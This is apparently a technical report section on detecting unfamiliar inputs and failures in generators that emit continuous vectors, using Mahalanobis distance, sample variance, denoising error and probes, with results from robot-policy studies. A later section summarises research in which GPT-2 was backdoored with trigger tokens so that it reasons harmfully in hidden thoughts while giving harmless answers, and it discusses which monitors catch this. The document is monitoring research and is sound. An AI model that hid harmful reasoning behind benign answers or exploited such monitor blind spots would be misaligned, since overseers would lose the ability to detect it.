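A detector can score two kinds of prompt state in ELF, which removes noise from all of a text's embeddings at once. The first is the prompt's clean embeddings, which Hu and colleagues place in front of the response's noisy ones. These come from T5, a separate pre-trained encoder, so they can be scored before denoising starts, much as Ren and colleagues scored the encoder states of their summariser. This score measures how far a prompt is from the reference prompts in T5's representation. The second is ELF's own hidden states, which would reflect more of what ELF has learned but may vary with the noise in the response.

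### Emitted vectors

A score computed only from a vector that CALM emits cannot detect that a phrase is out of place, because the encoder that defines those vectors ignores context. Suppose the phrase "two tablespoons of salt" fills one group of four tokens. It is ordinary in a cookbook but alarming in a medical answer about high blood pressure. The encoder gives it the same mean μ and noise level σ in both texts, so its vector has the same distribution in both. This limit applies to MD, nearest-neighbour search and better density models.

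Averaging the vectors over a whole text would recover some information, since medical answers and recipes use different phrases. But the average ignores the order of the groups of four, so shuffling them would leave the score unchanged.

An emitted vector can also reveal an error in the generative head, the small network that produces it. To check for one, decode the vector z into four tokens, encode those tokens again, and compute

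(z₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + … + (z₁₂₈ − μ₁₂₈)²/σ₁₂₈².

If the head has learned the encoder's distribution, this sum averages 128 with a standard deviation of 16. A much larger value means the head has produced a vector unlike those the encoder makes for the same tokens. This is a fault in the generation step and is only weak evidence about whether the text is unfamiliar.

Whether a generator has this limitation depends on its embedding. ELF learns to produce T5 embeddings, which depend on the words on both sides, so its final vectors could in principle reveal a phrase in the wrong context. LangFlow uses a fixed embedding for each vocabulary token, so its final vectors share CALM's limitation.

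### When MD reduces to squared length

If CALM's vectors followed a standard normal distribution, their mean would be zero and their covariance matrix would be the identity matrix I. MD would then be

MD(z) = (z − 0)ᵀ I⁻¹ (z − 0) = z₁² + … + z₁₂₈²,

the squared length of the vector. A detector would need no reference set. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses this shortcut to monitor beam profiles, which an autoencoder compresses into three numbers each.

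The shortcut is tempting because CALM's autoencoder also has a training penalty that pulls its vectors towards a standard normal distribution. For one coordinate the penalty is

−½ (1 + log σ² − σ² − μ²).

However, Shao and colleagues multiply this penalty by only 0.001. Moving a coordinate's mean from 1 to 2 raises the penalty by 1.5 but the training loss by 0.0015. By comparison, a token that the decoder recovers with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. The distribution of the vectors can therefore be far from a standard normal if that helps the decoder recover the tokens.

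The researchers also stop rewarding the model for lowering a coordinate's penalty once it falls to 0.5. Without this floor, 71 of the 128 coordinates turned into noise unrelated to the text. Such coordinates would have diluted MD, as the uninformative directions did in earlier examples.

Assuming a standard normal distribution could make the detector miss all but the most extreme vectors. If each coordinate's variance were 0.5 instead of 1, the squared length of familiar vectors would average 64. The 95% threshold for 128 standard normal coordinates is about 155, roughly 11 standard deviations above that average. There is little reason to take this risk, because the covariance matrix is easy to estimate. It has only 8,256 distinct entries, and CALM's small encoder can quickly produce the vectors needed.

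### Scoring a vector in its context

The backbone state depends on all the preceding text, so combining it with the emitted vector could overcome the context problem. A simple version predicts the vector z from the backbone state h by linear regression and measures how far the actual vector is from the prediction:

(z − ẑ(h))ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ(h)),

where ẑ(h) is the prediction and S is the covariance of the prediction errors on reference texts.

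Suppose h is a single number, 1 in recipes and −1 in medical answers, and z is 1 for a phrase typical of recipes and −1 for one typical of medical answers. Both have variance 1, and I assume their correlation is 0.9. If h is ignored, either phrase has an MD of 1. In a recipe, the predicted value of z is 0.9 and the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The recipe phrase then scores (1 − 0.9)²/0.19 ≈ 0.05, and the medical phrase scores (−1 − 0.9)²/0.19 = 19.

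This score is part of the ordinary MD for h and z joined end to end, which splits exactly into two parts:

MD(h, z) = MD(h) + (z − ẑ(h))ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ(h)).

The first part measures how unusual the context is, and the second measures how unusual the phrase is in that context. Keeping them separate is better because the context has many more dimensions, and its random variation could hide an odd phrase.

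The conditional score needs more data because its regression has 131,200 coefficients when the backbone states have 1,024 dimensions, while the covariance of the vectors alone has 8,256 numbers. A 200-token text provides about 50 pairs of states and vectors, but neighbouring pairs share most of their context, so they provide less information than 50 independent examples would. Reducing the backbone state to 50 directions would leave 6,528 coefficients, but could discard the directions that matter for the regression.

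A single prediction also cannot represent several correct continuations. In the earlier example of a meeting on Monday or Friday, the linear prediction lies between the vectors for the two days, so a malformed vector near the midpoint could score better than the vector for either correct phrase. One alternative is to find reference texts with similar backbone states and compare z with the vectors that followed them. This allows several continuations, but it needs many reference examples for every kind of context.

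### Denoising states and the noise level

ELF mixes a clean embedding x with noise ε according to z_t = t x + (1 − t) ε. If each coordinate of x has mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar text, each coordinate of z_t has variance t² + (1 − t)², which is 1 for clean text (t = 1) and 0.5 halfway through denoising (t = 0.5).

If a detector compared halfway states, which have 768 coordinates, with clean reference states, their average MD would be 384 instead of 768. Practically every halfway state would score as more familiar than real text, including those from unfamiliar inputs. The detector therefore needs reference states with the same noise level as the states it scores.

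Even with matching reference states, early steps contain little evidence about the response. If an unfamiliar text shifts a coordinate of x by 3, the shift adds this much to MD at each noise level:

- 9 at t = 1, where the text is clean
- 3² × 0.5²/0.5 = 4.5 at t = 0.5
- 3² × 0.1²/0.82 = 0.11 at t = 0.1

The backbone state can be informative earlier because it also depends on the prompt, which stays free of noise throughout. *VLA-FAIL* uses this property in robot controllers that generate movements by a similar denoising process. The method draws one random noise vector, starts every reference and test input from it at t = 0, and runs the network once per input. Because the noise is the same for all inputs, their states differ only because of what the robot observes. The method uses t = 0 because pure noise is a normal starting point for any input, whereas at later steps a partly denoised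 movement that suits one situation would be unusual in another.

The same procedure should work for ELF's prompts, but the result may depend on the noise vector. *VLA-FAIL* reports an average detection score of 0.62 out of 1 on one kitchen task, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82 across three noise draws. Averaging the distances from several fixed draws could guard against this.

*VLA-FAIL* also fits a separate mean and covariance for each position in the planned movement and keeps the largest distance. This worked better than one covariance for all positions. Hu and colleagues trained ELF on sequences of 1,024 tokens. With 768 dimensions, a separate covariance matrix for each position would mean estimating about 302 million distinct numbers in total, so neighbouring positions would have to share a matrix.

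The vectors that Coconut uses as intermediate thoughts also change from step to step. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) plotted six successive thoughts for 8,792 arithmetic problems. Coconut's thoughts occupied a different region at each step, although the pattern was unclear in the related model CODI. A detector for Coconut should therefore compare each thought with reference thoughts from the same step.

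Aswal and colleagues found that thoughts often influenced the answer through only a few directions of the hidden state, whereas MD sums deviations across all directions. In one variant of Coconut with a modified training schedule, removing the thoughts raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%.

### Real text and generated text as references

A prompt comes from a person, so a reference set of human-written prompts is a fair comparison. Choosing a reference set for the model's own output is harder. These generators are trained on states produced by real text, but during generation each state depends on what the model has already written, which differs slightly from human writing even when it is good.

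Small differences between generated and real text can cause many false alarms. Suppose a detector uses 1,024-dimensional backbone states from real text, and the model's good outputs differ from real text by 0.3 standard deviations in every direction. This adds 1,024 × 0.3² = 92 to their average MD, about twice the standard deviation of real-text scores. A threshold that accepts 95% of real texts would flag more than 60% of the good outputs.

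Fitting the detector to the model's own outputs would remove this difference, but the detector would then score the model's usual faults as normal. This may have happened in Hofmann and colleagues' rerun on summaries.

One compromise is to fit the distance to human-written text but set the threshold on outputs that someone has checked. The detector would then flag good outputs at the intended false-alarm rate, and it could still flag bad ones that are far from human writing. Another option is relative Mahalanobis distance with a background set of the model's own outputs on broad data, as Ren and colleagues used. The background distance then reflects some of what all generated text has in common.

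The reference outputs must also use the same generation settings as the outputs being scored. Lowering CALM's sampling temperature makes probable phrases more likely, so its outputs contain fewer rare ones. ELF has more to match, because its network also receives its own prediction from the previous step, and users can choose the number of steps and whether to add fresh noise during generation. Producing reference states by mixing real text with noise takes little compute, but these states don't follow the same path as those from actual generation. A true match requires running the full generation process on familiar prompts and saving the states at each step.

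### Failure detection in robot policies

The closest experiments with continuous outputs use vision-language-action models, which read camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's next movements. *VLA-FAIL* fitted MD to two such models, X-VLA and π0.5, using each model's fine-tuning data. The fitting needed no examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* then tested whether high distances predicted that the robot would fail its task.

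The table gives the average area under the precision–recall curve for a large set of simulated tasks. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. Random guessing scores the share of runs that fail, which differs between robot models, so figures for different models aren't comparable.

| Signal | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
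| MD on last-layer states | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Entropy of 32 sampled movements | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Denoising error | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement between successive plans, 32 samples | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Disagreement between successive plans, one sample | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| MD combined with one-sample disagreement | 0.94 | 0.72 |

MD did better than the entropy of sampled movements on X-VLA but worse on π0.5. It was never the best signal in these averages, but it usually raised the alarm earlier than the one-sample disagreement and added only a few milliseconds to each decision. Two learned alternatives to MD, applied to the same states, did no better on average in a measure that rewards early detection. More flexible density models also brought little benefit in the earlier results on images.

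CALM has no direct counterpart to disagreement between successive plans, because it doesn't replan a passage. In ELF, one could measure how much the predicted text changes between denoising steps. *VLA-FAIL* also warns that its detectors can miss failures in which the robot behaves consistently, such as confidently ignoring an instruction. A fluent wrong answer from a language model may be equally hard to detect.

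*SAFE* (2025) compares more types of detector, but only some of its results concern continuous outputs. Those results come from π0 and a reproduction of it called π0*, which generate movements by removing noise. OpenVLA, π0-FAST and the model in the real-robot experiments choose tokens and then convert them into movements.

The distance scores in *SAFE* need labelled failures, as do its trained probes, which are small networks that predict failure from the same states. Each distance score is the distance to states from successful runs minus the distance to states from failed runs, which resembles relative Mahalanobis distance with failures as the background set. Because the scores use failure labels, their results can't show how well a novelty detector without labels would perform. The variance of ten sampled movements can be computed without these labels.

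The table gives the AUROC for tasks that were in the detector's training data and for new ones.

| Score | π0, known tasks | π0, new tasks | π0*, known tasks | π0*, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.771 | 0.743 | 0.884 | 0.528 |
| kNN, cosine distance | 0.758 | 0.703 | 0.902 | 0.713 |
| Learned density model | 0.768 | 0.732 | 0.888 | 0.747 |
| Variance of ten sampled movements | 0.772 | 0.752 | 0.684 | 0.679 |
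| Probe that reads states in sequence | 0.770 | 0.711 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Probe that scores each state separately | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.895 | 0.848 |

On π0, the distance scores did about as well as the probes, and the variance of sampled movements was slightly better than all of them. On π0*, the distances worked well for known tasks, but MD fell almost to chance on new ones while the probes remained useful, possibly because states from a new task are far from both the successes and the failures, so the difference between the two distances is mostly noise. The result is uncertain because each random split held out only one of four tasks per robot type.

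The researchers scored all runs of a task at the same point in time because, in one simulator, successful runs end early while failed runs always continue to the time limit. Otherwise, a detector that only counted elapsed time would have identified every failure there. A similar test on text would need to control for response length.

A small reference set can easily mislead. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), MD detected every out-of-distribution run from the internal states of a video-predicting model but tended to overfit the data used to set the threshold.

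These experiments resemble text generation in that a transformer produces continuous outputs and the detector reads its hidden states. But detection is probably easier for the robot models, because they are fine-tuned on a limited set of tasks, which gives a clear reference set, and a simulator can determine whether a task succeeded. Text prompts are far more varied, and good answers can take many forms. The robot results make it plausible that MD still works when the output is continuous, but they can't be used to predict its AUROC on text.

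### Labelled probes on continuous thoughts

The most relevant safety experiment on a language model is Ramjee's *Ulterior Motives* (2026). Ramjee tested whether a model that reasons in vectors could reason about causing harm while giving a harmless answer, and whether a detector could identify such reasoning. He trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to reason about 12,000 social situations in the style of Coconut.

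The training data contained two artificial trigger tokens. With the arming trigger alone, the model was trained to reason immorally but still give a moral answer. With both the arming and release triggers, it was trained to reason and answer immorally. The release trigger alone had no effect. In tests, the model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time with no trigger, 91.7% with the arming trigger alone and 12.4% with both.

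Ramjee then trained a logistic regression on each of six thoughts to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. He tested each one on the harder comparison between the arming trigger alone and no trigger, where the answers are nearly the same. The AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first thought to 0.651 at the sixth. He concludes that monitors should examine early thoughts, before the model settles on its answer.

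These probes needed labels, and the experiment did not test MD, kNN or any other distance from familiar data. The experiment shows that the thoughts contained information distinguishing the two conditions, but a distance score might not have detected it.

It is also unclear how much of that information concerned immoral reasoning. In both the training and test comparisons, only one group of prompts contained the arming trigger. A probe that merely detected traces of this token would also have succeeded, and its accuracy would have fallen if the traces faded over successive thoughts. Adding an unrelated token to harmless prompts would help separate the two explanations.

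The distance score would also depend on how the reference set treats the two-fifths of training examples that contained the arming trigger and immoral reasoning. If the reference set included all the training data, hidden states from these examples would count as familiar. To flag such states, someone would first have to identify these examples and remove them from the reference set.

This model is closer to a text generator than a robot controller is, since it reads prompts and answers in words. However, it uses vectors only for intermediate thoughts. Its misbehaviour was also planted, so a naturally misaligned model might leave different traces.

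### Other signals that don't need token probabilities

The simplest alternative to distance is to generate several outputs for the same prompt and measure how much they vary, which needs no reference set. In CALM, repeated draws take little compute, and sometimes no extra compute, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 already involves drawing a batch of phrases and favouring those that occur more than once. If ten draws contain one phrase three times, another twice and five others once each, 4 of the 45 possible pairs match. That share, about 0.09, estimates how strongly the model's choices agree.

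Comparing the decoded phrases is better than comparing the vectors. If the head reproduces the encoder's noise of about 0.3 per coordinate, two vectors for the same phrase are typically about 4.8 apart, so the vectors would vary even if the model were certain of the phrase.

Coconut produces the same thoughts each time it runs on the same input. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds controlled noise to the hidden states to create different reasoning paths, then measures confidence by how much the answers agree. It doesn't require further training.

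Variation among samples measures something different from distance. It can be high for a familiar prompt with many good answers, and low when a model makes the same mistake every time. Agnimo and colleagues describe MD as a measure of familiarity rather than confidence in a response, so the two signals could complement each other. One could combine them by adding their percentiles, as Ren and colleagues did with distance and perplexity.

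Denoising error suits models such as ELF. To compute it, one adds noise to a text's embeddings and measures how badly the network recovers the originals. A large error suggests that the text is unfamiliar, but a reliable estimate needs several noise levels and random draws, each requiring a separate pass through the network. In the robot experiments, denoising error did no better than MD on average. Like perplexity, it may also fail to flag highly repetitive text, which is probably easy to reconstruct.

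CALM has no denoising process, but its training objective could serve a similar purpose. At each point in a prompt, one can draw several vectors from the head and compare them with the encoder's vector for the text that follows. In the earlier one-coordinate example, a head that outputs 0 and 1 equally often gets an energy score of −0.5 if the true vector is 0. If the true vector is 3, the score falls to 0.5 − 2 × 2.5 = −4.5, which indicates a much more surprising continuation. Shao and colleagues reject this score for comparing models because its size depends on the autoencoder. That objection doesn't apply when a detector compares prompts within one model. The score would be a natural substitute for a prompt's perplexity, although, like perplexity, it could rate unfamiliar but predictable text as unsurprising.

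Trained probes are the best choice when someone has labelled examples of the problem and expects future cases to be similar. In the π0* experiments, they performed much better than MD on new tasks. However, a probe trained on known failures may not react to a new kind of failure, whereas a distance score responds to any change that moves the hidden state away from the reference set.
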